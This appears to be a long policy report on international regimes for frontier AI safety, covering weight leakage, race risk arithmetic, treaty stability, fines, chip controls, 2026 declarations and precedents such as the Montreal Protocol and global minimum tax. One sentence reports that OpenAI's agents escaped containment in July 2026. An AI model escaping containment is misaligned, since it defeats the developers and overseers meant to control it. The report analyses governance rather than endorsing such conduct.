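Scarce chips limit who can train a frontier model, because training takes enormous computing power. Copying the finished weights takes almost none, so it can get around that limit. Thurnherr warns that rival states could catch up with the leading companies more quickly if they obtained the weights. She also warns that misuse would become more likely if the weights reached malicious groups, which she assumes are unlikely to follow safety procedures. A developer can also publish its weights deliberately. The rule's safeguards no longer bind people who use stolen or published weights.

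Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a copied model in a local data centre falls behind without its developer's support. That limits the commercial damage but not the danger of misuse, since a model that can help build a weapon keeps that ability when a better model appears.

Wider participation can increase this form of leakage if it gives more people access. Suppose each institution that holds a model's weights has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year. The annual risk of at least one leak is 2.0% with two institutions and 9.6% with ten. Thurnherr makes the same point about information in general. She proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes share standards for testing and risk management with their partners by default, but withhold model weights, access to unreleased models and pre-release results from the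 wider network. It is harder to decide whether to share detailed testing methods, because other institutes need them to test models but a criminal could use them to elicit dangerous abilities. A regime can therefore include many countries without giving them all the same access, although countries with less access have to rely more on trust.

### Whether a partial rule hands over the lead

Some opponents of a partial rule argue that it would slow careful developers and let reckless ones overtake them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't discuss a safety levy, but they give a reason to fear this. They argue that an AI race led by authoritarian governments would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents, because such governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. They say these conditions produced the Chernobyl disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea.

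This argument draws on history and offers no direct evidence about AI laboratories. OpenAI operates in a democracy, and its agents escaped containment in July 2026. It is hard to tell from public information whose laboratories are more careful. But the concern applies to any outsider that takes more risks than the participants do, whatever type of government it operates under.

The concern is strongest if only the developer that finishes first can cause a catastrophe. Suppose that without a rule, the careful developers have a 90% chance of finishing first and a 2% chance of causing a disaster if they do, while a reckless outsider has a 10% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does. The total risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. Now suppose a rule cuts the careful developers' risk to 0.2% but slows them down. If the outsider's chance of finishing first rises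 to 20%, the total risk still falls to 2.2%. If the outsider's chance rises above about 27%, the rule increases the total risk.

So the objection is right if an outsider is close behind and much more dangerous, and the rule slows the participants a lot. The last condition is the easiest to dispute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the belief that safety work takes away from progress the "Low Drag Assumption", and notes that some race models build it in by making unsafe developers faster. As Thurnherr says, research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, and customers will pay for reliability. But some safety measures clearly do slow developers down, as a long approval process before training would.

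Part of the reply comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who also say that a close race pressures democracies to cut corners, while a clear lead allows genuine oversight. If so, developers with a large lead can give up some of it to improve safety. If they refused to give up any, they would lose the main safety benefit of having a lead.

Another reply is that the outsider may not gain much by racing. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, act65 (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, describes AI development as a game in which each side does best by racing while the other holds back, so both race. But winning is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning alone at 100, sharing the lead safely at 60, and losing control at −100. If its rivals hold back, it gains by racing only if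 it thinks the chance of losing control is below 20%.

The reply therefore persuades only governments that believe the risk is high. As act65 notes, the prize can drive the race even if it isn't real, as long as decision-makers believe in it. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 1% will still want to stay outside the rule, even if the true figure is 30%.

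## What makes states join and stay in

A government that accepts the danger may still prefer to free-ride, and no world authority can force it to join a safety regime. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a treaty under these conditions. In his model, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

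### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

Suppose ten identical states can each reduce the risk from frontier training. Each unit of risk removed is worth $1 billion to every state, no matter which state removes it. Removing *q* units costs a state *q*²/2 billion dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last.

A state acting alone removes one unit, because each further unit would cost more than the $1 billion benefit to itself. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so each removes three units in a treaty of three and ten in a treaty of ten.

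| Members | Units each member removes | Net benefit to a member | Its net benefit if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | $11.5bn | $11.5bn |
| 4 | 4 | $14.0bn | $15.5bn |
| 7 | 7 | $27.5bn | $39.5bn |
| 10 | 10 | $50.0bn | $81.5bn |

Without a treaty, each state would get $9.5 billion, and every state does far better under the treaty of ten. But each member would do better still by leaving while the other nine stayed in. The largest stable treaty has three members and achieves only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

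Even the treaty of three holds only because, if one member leaves, the other two each cut back from three units to two. The leaver saves $4 billion in costs and loses $4 billion in benefits, so it has no reason to leave. In the treaty of ten, the leaver saves $49.5 billion and loses $18 billion, so it gains by leaving.

In Barrett's full model, each further cut can bring less benefit than the last. A large coalition can then be stable, but only if full cooperation would add little to what countries would do anyway. That happens when the early cuts are so valuable that each country makes most of them in its own interest. He reached a similar conclusion for countries that interact repeatedly and can punish one another.

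Barrett's model is less discouraging for frontier AI than for the climate in one respect, because few states can host frontier training. If only three could, a stable treaty might include them all. But the model assumes that countries don't care who is ahead. A treaty of three is only just stable in the example, so any military or commercial advantage from leaving would break it.

### Waiting for a minimum number to join

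Negotiators can write a treaty that takes effect only once enough states have joined. If the treaty in the example requires all ten, no state can stay out and still benefit from the others joining. Refusing would leave a state with $9.5 billion instead of $50 billion, so each state joins.

This solves the problem of joining better than the problem of staying. Even if the treaty also said it would end when any state left, the other nine would each get $41.5 billion by continuing without that state and $9.5 billion by disbanding. A state thinking of leaving would know that the others would want to continue, so the threat of ending the treaty would be less likely to deter it.

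A high participation minimum also gives every essential state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it only after the European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization.

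An AI treaty could take effect once countries with a minimum share of computing power have joined. In the 2025 figures given earlier, the United States had about three-quarters of advanced AI clusters and China had 14%. At those shares, a 90% minimum would let either country block the treaty, while a 70% minimum would let only the United States block it. The lower minimum makes it easier for the treaty to start, but the treaty could then slow American developers without China having joined.

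### Payments and unequal duties

Members could pay an outsider to join. In the example, a fourth state loses $1.5 billion by joining a treaty of three, while each of the original members gains $2.5 billion. If each original member paid the newcomer $0.5 billion, the payments would cover its loss and leave each of them with a gain of $2 billion.

But each original member could then do better by leaving, with $15.5 billion outside compared with $13.5 billion inside. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993) that payments can enlarge a coalition if some members commit to staying. Payments also work better when states differ, since one that cares a lot about the risk can pay one that cares little.

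The alternative is to ask less of some members. The 1992 UN climate convention uses the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and under the Kyoto Protocol only industrialised countries had binding emissions targets. That brought in poorer countries but helped to drive away the United States, which would have paid the most. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that bound the United States without also requiring developing countries to limit their emissions.

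States can have different duties under the same safety standards. A state with no frontier developers could promise to report large chip purchases and refuse to host unsafe training, which would be a small burden. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes cost-sharing along these lines in its draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The major economies would pay for early monitoring, when it is most expensive, and poorer members would get technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work.

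A related proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Members would fund an inspection agency on a scale based on UN contributions, with a floor and a ceiling. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats on the treaty's 15-member council, but no veto. The lack of a veto might reassure smaller states but make the treaty harder to sell in Washington and Beijing.

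### Clubs with trade penalties

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, making it expensive to stay outside. He preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon in each product, which is complicated to calculate and covers too little trade to persuade a government to join.

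Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and tariffs of up to 10%. No club lasted without a tariff. A tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all the regions when the target price was $25, but even a 10% tariff attracted few when it was $100.

In the ten-state example, the penalty needed to keep states in the agreement rises much faster than the duty they take on. Suppose each member must remove a fixed *q* units, whatever the others do. A state that leaves gains (*q* − 1)²/2 billion dollars, so the penalty must be at least that large. The minimum penalty is $2 billion for a duty of three units and $8 billion for a duty of five.

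Tariffs also solve part of the credibility problem that minimum membership leaves unsolved. A large economy can gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there, so members have less reason to waive the tariff for an outsider. But Nordhaus's model leaves out retaliation, and he acknowledged that trade law would have to change to permit the tariffs.

For frontier AI, the penalty must also outweigh any strategic advantage a government expects from staying out. A tariff of a few percent is unlikely to persuade a government that thinks its military position is at stake. A club without the United States would also have the difficulty of penalising the country that hosts most frontier training and supplies many of the club's members with AI services.

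### Market access for certified jurisdictions

A narrower penalty applies only to AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as international bodies already check states' rules for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The organisation would check whether a country's regulator enforces the agreed standards, and the regulator would still supervise the companies.

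The certificate would be valuable because members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to adopt both restrictions to keep its own certificate, so a member that quietly continued this trade would risk losing certification.

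Certifying a country is simpler for an international body than inspecting every company, and it exposes fewer secrets to foreigners. But it works only if the body is willing to fail a powerful country. If goods made with uncertified models were banned, an importer would struggle to tell whether a foreign engineer had used one to design a car part. As AI spreads, the ban would come to cover almost everything a country sells. A ban that broad would hurt importers too, so governments might not enforce it.

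Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would put a similar condition on AI developers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, along with EU members, admit AI products to their combined markets only if the developers accept independent audits and testing before release. Developers might comply to keep their customers even if Washington refused to join.

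That makes it one of the few remedies that could work without the United States or China. But it would apply only to models put on the market, so, like a charge on sales, it would not cover accidents during testing or models that a developer trains only for its own research.

### Access to chips

Chips are harder to replace than customers because few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American firms design most AI chips, with Nvidia far ahead, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips also need.

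A coalition of these countries could offer chips only to its members. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would let only members own AI chips or factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. The pressure to join would grow as outsiders' existing chips wore out and became obsolete.

The same control makes leaving harder. A departing member would keep its chips, which in most cases would have come from the coalition. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would therefore require a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters. The other members probably could not hold a nuclear-armed state to that, although losing access to new chips and spare parts would still hurt it.

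Denial also gives outsiders a reason to build their own supply chain, as China is trying to do at every step of the chain. It therefore works best as a temporary incentive, and members waste it if they impose it before offering terms the outsider could accept.

### Fines that discourage joining

States and developers that join can still cheat. A heavy fine could deter them, but inspectors make mistakes, so honest members also have to consider the chance of being fined.

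Suppose membership is worth $3 billion to a developer and following the rules costs it $1 billion. Secretly breaking them would gain it $2 billion, after the cost of hiding what it did. Inspectors catch a cheat 40% of the time and wrongly punish an honest member 5% of the time. With a fine *F*, the developer follows the rules only if:

(0.40 − 0.05) × *F* > $2 billion

It joins as an honest member only if:

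$3 billion − $1 billion − 0.05 × *F* > 0

The fine must be above $5.7 billion to deter cheating and below $40 billion to keep membership worthwhile for honest developers. That range gives a regulator plenty of room, but it is much narrower if membership is worth little. If membership is worth $2 billion, an honest developer would join under a $6 billion fine but not under a $30 billion one.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of punishing an honest member | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine that honest members accept |
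|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | $5.7bn | $40bn |
| 80% | 5% | $2.7bn | $40bn |
| 40% | 25% | $13.3bn | $8bn |

Better detection lowers the fine needed to deter cheats without making honest members any less willing to join. In the last row no fine works, because any fine large enough to deter cheats would also drive honest developers away. Reducing false accusations therefore helps both to deter cheats and to keep honest developers in.

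States' willingness to join also depends on how much of the world's frontier computing the regime already covers. If membership is worth $5 billion multiplied by that share, a regime with a $6 billion fine can attract honest members once it covers 26% of frontier computing. With a $30 billion fine, it must cover 50%. A new regime would do better to start with moderate fines and good inspections, then raise the fines as it grows.

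Better detection has drawbacks in practice. Inspectors who catch more cheats by treating more behaviour as suspicious will also accuse more honest members. More intrusive inspections may avoid that problem but still put states off, since they could expose commercial or military secrets. Fining a company under a treaty is also much easier than fining a great power. The realistic penalties for a great power are trade restrictions and the loss of chips.

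### Whether a coalition without everyone is enough

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement against superintelligence can work even if some countries don't join. A coalition that controls chips, chip factories and cloud services could make dangerous training slow and easy to notice elsewhere. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research abroad, and would ban AI services from non-member countries so that careless firms couldn't undercut careful ones. If a project continued anyway, members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

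The team accepts that partial coverage cannot remove all the risk. A few researchers moving abroad could greatly strengthen a programme there, and better algorithms would gradually reduce the number of chips that programme needed. Companies in undecided countries would also lobby against joining, since they could make huge profits if they succeeded and would not bear most of the damage if they failed.

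The coalition in this argument includes both the United States and China. The team says a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the second-place country would catch up and carry on. By this reasoning, the coalition could work without many smaller states, but there is little support for an American-led coalition that tries to contain China.

The objection to such a coalition is that excluding states worsens the rivalry the regime needs to reduce. A state without access to chips has less to lose from breaking the rules, and its leaders can say that safety is an excuse for keeping it behind. India made this complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, the year India tested nuclear weapons again.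 Ten years later, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their restrictions, although it had never joined the NPT.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, and *If Anyone Builds It* notes that it is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing, and North Korea did so after leaving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants adherence at least as high as the NPT's, but it also says a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's caution, in which case four exceptions would be far too many.

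Whether excluding a state makes sense depends on what that state can do in response. A small state that could never make its own chips may resent the coalition but can do little about it. China can build chips, train models close to the frontier and retaliate. Leaving it out would probably turn the regime into one side of a race, so the terms for China to join matter more than the penalties for staying out.

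### Who had joined what by mid-November 2026

Governments and companies signed several texts on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026.

| Text | Who signed | Notable absences | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, then nine more countries | United States, China | Requests for mandatory testing, common standards and a possible international institution |
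| White House accord, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Developers outside the United States | Voluntary safety measures |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Between six and nine governments, and nine or ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Plans for a common evaluation framework, national standards and incident reports |
| San Francisco declaration, 15 November | United States and nine partners | China | Cooperation on secure AI supply chains |

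The September call, which had 22 original signatories, asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It sets no thresholds, creates no agency and binds nobody (Hindustan Times, 2026). The two leading AI powers, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

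Nine more countries signed soon afterwards. At a follow-up meeting in late October, the leaders discussed practical cooperation. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that Wong suggested starting with a pilot scheme for sharing reports of accidents and near misses. The scheme would be modest, but it would give governments some of the evidence needed for a levy or standard.

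Free-riding explains why these texts require so little, but it doesn't explain the absences very well, because signatories had to do almost nothing. Britain's case suggests another reason. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* quotes the former cabinet minister Darren Jones as saying that Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models, and that this is partly why the government would want to stay aligned with Washington. If he is right, access works as a club benefit here too, except that it draws Britain towards the country that opposes common rules.

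It is uncertain which governments have joined the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl published a list the next day that adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. But according to Elbalad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan had decided not to sign because it was too early to settle on a particular approach. Unless Japan reversed that decision, the confirmed total is below nine.

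Those who did sign promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country could comply with a different standard. The developers also promised to be able to shut their models down, including during training and internal use, which goes further than a rule limited to products on sale. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has yet explained how governments would enforce these promises. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that without regulators to follow it up, the declaration "will never work".

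Some companies were more willing than their home government to sign an international text. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris declaration and the White House accord, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and in October around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards, arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

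Some critics think governments should spend less effort on a global agreement. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, says negotiations would take years while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could rein in the leading developers now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by making developers liable. Since most frontier developers are American, firm enforcement by Washington would do more than dozens of signatures from countries without any. But it would not reach China's developers, and it needs the same political will in Washington as a treaty.

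The United States and China have so far dealt with each other directly. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that their officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September and promised further talks on safety. The two countries have since agreed on human involvement in military decisions. These steps limit accidents and misunderstandings without slowing either country's developers, which may be why both could accept them. If the two ever agreed on a common rule, they could offer other countries access to chips in return for joining.

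A chip club is already forming, but without a safety condition. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain as America's partners in the San Francisco declaration, with Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to follow. At least three of the nine, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates, had also signed the September call. They could ask for safety standards as a condition of membership, but the United States leads the group and the US president has rejected global rules for AI.

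## What earlier uniform international rules achieved

American opposition has stalled a worldwide charge on ship emissions and won American companies an exemption from much of the global minimum tax. But the United States also helped lead the negotiations for two of the most widely applied international rules, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Basel standards for bank capital. None of these four rules fully meets all three textbook conditions.

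| Rule | Who takes part | Burden | Choice of method | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Every UN member | Later deadlines and funding for poorer countries | Free within national limits | Trade limits, reporting, conditional aid | About 99% of ozone-depleting chemicals phased out |
| Ship emissions charge, approved 2025 | Not yet adopted | Same limits and prices for all large ships | Any fuel or technology | Flag and port states | No charge before 2029 |
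| Global minimum tax, 2021 | 147 jurisdictions accept it, but adoption is optional | 15% floor, with an exemption for US groups | Countries keep their own tax systems | Other countries collect the shortfall | Estimated €79–109 billion in its first year |
| Basel standards, 1988 | Over 100 countries, in some form | Same ratio, unequal risk weights | Banks may use their own models, with approval | National supervisors | Large banks hold far more capital than in 2011 |

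### Delays, payments and trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the rule, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for ending CFC production in those countries forward to 1996.

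Each country had to keep its production and consumption below a limit but could choose how. The United States issued tradable allowances and added a tax that started at $1.37 a pound. The protocol also weights each chemical by the ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8, so countries could begin with whichever CFCs were cheapest to replace. Christoph's risk multiplier for permits for computing would work similarly, except that scientists could calculate the ozone weights from laboratory measurements and atmospheric models.

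The rules deliberately placed a lighter burden on developing countries. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. Even so, China and India joined only after industrialised countries set up a fund in 1990 to pay the extra costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund still operates, with a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026.

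Members also stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by proving that it was complying with the protocol. The protocol raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. The parties decided in 1993 that this was impractical because customs officers couldn't identify the goods. A ban on products designed with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

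The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which researchers prepare for the treaty's members, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year and two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The simulation probably overstates what the treaty achieved, because some countries had begun to restrict CFCs on their own, including the United States, which banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

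The treaty also had unusually favourable economics. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the same cuts would have brought the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times their cost. This fits Barrett's theory of treaties, which predicts that large coalitions last when members would do much of what the treaty requires anyway. A government that expected similar benefits from acting alone on frontier AI would regulate its own developers without waiting for a treaty.

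Compliance was good but not perfect. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and global emissions fell back by 2019. The few years of illegal production delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

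Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed on an amendment to cut HFCs too, on four different timetables. It took effect in 2019, almost four years before the United States ratified it.

### How the shipping charge would work

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a plan that comes closer to a safety levy because it would charge for the harm itself. It would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which the IMO says produce over 85% of the sector's emissions. Owners couldn't avoid the charge by registering a ship in another country, because the rule would apply under any flag and governments could inspect foreign ships in their ports.

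The charge depends on fuel intensity, the greenhouse gases released per megajoule of energy, from producing the fuel to burning it. The current average is 93.3 grams. Gabbatiss (2025) explains in *Q&A* that ships would face two limits in 2028, 4% and 17% below the reference level. They would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser limit and $100 for each tonne between the two.

Suppose a ship of average intensity burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil containing 400 million megajoules. It emits about 37,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It pays $380 a tonne on 1,490 of those tonnes and $100 a tonne on another 4,850, for a total of $1.05 million. The remaining 83% of its emissions are free, so the charge averages $28 a tonne across all of them. Under the yearly limits that S&P Global lists, the average would rise to about $43 by 2030.

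A ship that does better than the stricter limit earns units that it can sell to ships above the looser limit. Owners can therefore comply by using any fuel or technology, or by paying another owner to cut emissions. But ships above the looser limit save $380 for each tonne they cut, while ships between the two limits save $100. The IMO says the scheme is not "a uniform global carbon tax".

More than 60 countries with just over half of the world's fleet had supported a levy on every tonne. A UN study found that a levy of $150–300, with much of the money going to the poorest countries and small islands, would reduce world output less than the alternatives. Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia and others objected that a flat levy would make developing countries' exports more expensive. Negotiators dropped the levy to win wider agreement, although its supporters probably had enough votes to pass it.

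The compromise was weaker. Researchers at University College London expected it to cut emissions to 10% below their 2008 level by 2030, but the IMO's strategy calls for a cut of at least 20%. They also expected it to raise $11–12 billion a year at first, too little to reward clean fuels and help poorer countries as promised.

### Why the vote was adjourned, and what followed

IMO members approved the compromise by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025. China, India, Brazil and the European Union supported it, while the Pacific islands abstained because they wanted a stronger measure. To become law, it still needed two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to the relevant treaty.

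Before the October meeting, the US government threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions. President Trump announced that the United States would not comply. Delegates then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, with 21 abstentions, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*. If the same 106 delegations had voted on the charge itself, it would have needed 71 votes to pass, and only 49 had voted against the delay.

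The extra year did not produce an agreement. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the plan, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The plan survived the spring meeting unchanged, but talks in September ended with the main concerns unresolved. Another round ended on 4 December without a deal, postponing any charge until at least 2029, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. The United States now proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas. Saudi Arabia would let shipowners invest directly in projects to cut emissions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

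The United States blocked the charge although it had no formal veto and is not one of the largest shipping nations. Under IMO rules, an adopted amendment normally fails only if a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object to it. The United States instead deterred other governments from supporting the charge by threatening their trade and their officials. It could put similar pressure on supporters of an AI levy, and it also has legal authority over most of the leading developers, which it never had over the world's ships.

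The European Union still applies its own carbon price and fuel standard to shipping. Ship & Bunker expects other regions to create similar systems if global talks keep failing. Some emissions would then carry a price, but shipowners would face different rules on different routes.

### A tax that others can collect

The global minimum tax makes staying out less attractive, because other countries can collect the tax that a non-participating country doesn't. In 2021 more than 135 jurisdictions agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. No country has to adopt the tax, but those that agreed accept that others may apply it.

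Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring a deduction for payroll and equipment, the shortfall from the 15% minimum is $10 million. The country can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* describes the "undertaxed profits rule", which lets other countries where the group operates collect the money if neither charges enough. A country that keeps its tax low therefore mostly gives revenue to foreign governments.

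A safety levy could use the same device. If a developer's home state charged nothing, members could collect the missing amount from the developer's business in their markets. The developer could escape only by leaving those markets, and its home government would have a reason to collect the levy first. This would encourage participation without import bans or limits on chip supply. The device would be harder to apply to a military laboratory or a developer with no foreign business.

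It would also be vulnerable to retaliation. Trump declared on returning to office that the tax deal had "no force or effect" in the United States, according to Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). Congress considered a "revenge tax" aimed at countries that taxed American companies in this way. Congress dropped it in June 2025, and the G7 group of rich democracies then announced a separate arrangement for US-based multinationals, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

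The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosts the negotiations, published the terms on 5 January 2026 in *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy*. Some countries already impose minimum taxes on both the domestic and foreign profits of their companies, and groups based in a country that qualifies can opt out of top-up taxes collected by foreign headquarters countries and those charged under the undertaxed profits rule. The United States was the only country on the first list of qualifying countries, with effect from 2026. American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes in countries that have adopted them.

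This exemption weakens the rule's effect on low-tax countries. If such a country has no domestic top-up tax, other members can still tax a German group's profits there, but not those of an American group that has opted out. The American group pays only what the United States itself charges, so the country has a new reason to keep its tax low to attract American profits. The agreement requires countries with domestic top-up taxes to apply them equally to exempt groups, but it doesn't require every country to have one. Members will study the effects by 2029, including whether profits have moved to places without a domestic top-up tax.

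The 2026 agreement also lets countries give more favourable tax treatment for real investment. Suppose the group in the example pays only 5% because the host country grants it a $10 million credit for local production. Companies can now count such credits as tax paid, up to 5.5% of local payroll or depreciation, whichever is higher. With a payroll of $200 million, the limit is $11 million, so the full credit counts and the shortfall disappears. Governments negotiating an AI levy would probably come under pressure to allow similar credits, such as for building data centres, and these could cancel the incentive to train safely.

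The tax still seems to have raised money. WDEZ reports an OECD estimate of €79–109 billion ($90–124 billion) for 2024, the tax's first year, or 2.4–3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts. That is roughly 60% of the OECD's earlier forecast of $155–192 billion a year, published in *Summary economic impact assessment global minimum tax January 2024* (2024). A shortfall was likely in the first year, because the undertaxed profits rule started only in 2025 and a third of the forecast gain depended on reduced profit shifting.

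*MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began. Companies above the threshold paid higher effective tax rates, but there was limited evidence that the tax affected investment or jobs. This is mild evidence that a common minimum tax does not drive activity away. However, companies near the threshold are a poor guide to how the largest groups respond, and the results predate the American exemption.

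### Equal ratios and unequal risk weights in the Basel standards

The United States and Britain agreed on a common capital rule for their banks in 1987. They then pressed other countries to follow, especially Japan, because Japanese banks were winning business with much less capital. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, issued a wider version in 1988. Its standards are not legally binding, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted some form of them.

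Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors or taxpayers have to. The 1988 rule required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary business loan was weighted at 100%, so a $100 million loan needed $8 million of capital. A mortgage was weighted at 50%, so it needed half as much. The weights were crude, so banks could raise their returns by choosing the riskiest loans within each category.

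In 2004 the committee let large banks calculate weights with their own models if a supervisor approved. A bank that calculated a weight of 35% for the $100 million loan needed only $2.8 million of capital. The ratio was still 8% everywhere, but the burden now depended on each bank's estimate of its own risk.

The Basel Committee (2013), in *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book*, asked 32 large banks to assess the same loans to governments, banks and companies. Differences in their estimates could move some banks' reported capital ratios by up to 2 percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark, though 22 of the 32 stayed within one point. In a similar exercise with securities that banks trade, the capital required for one diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million.

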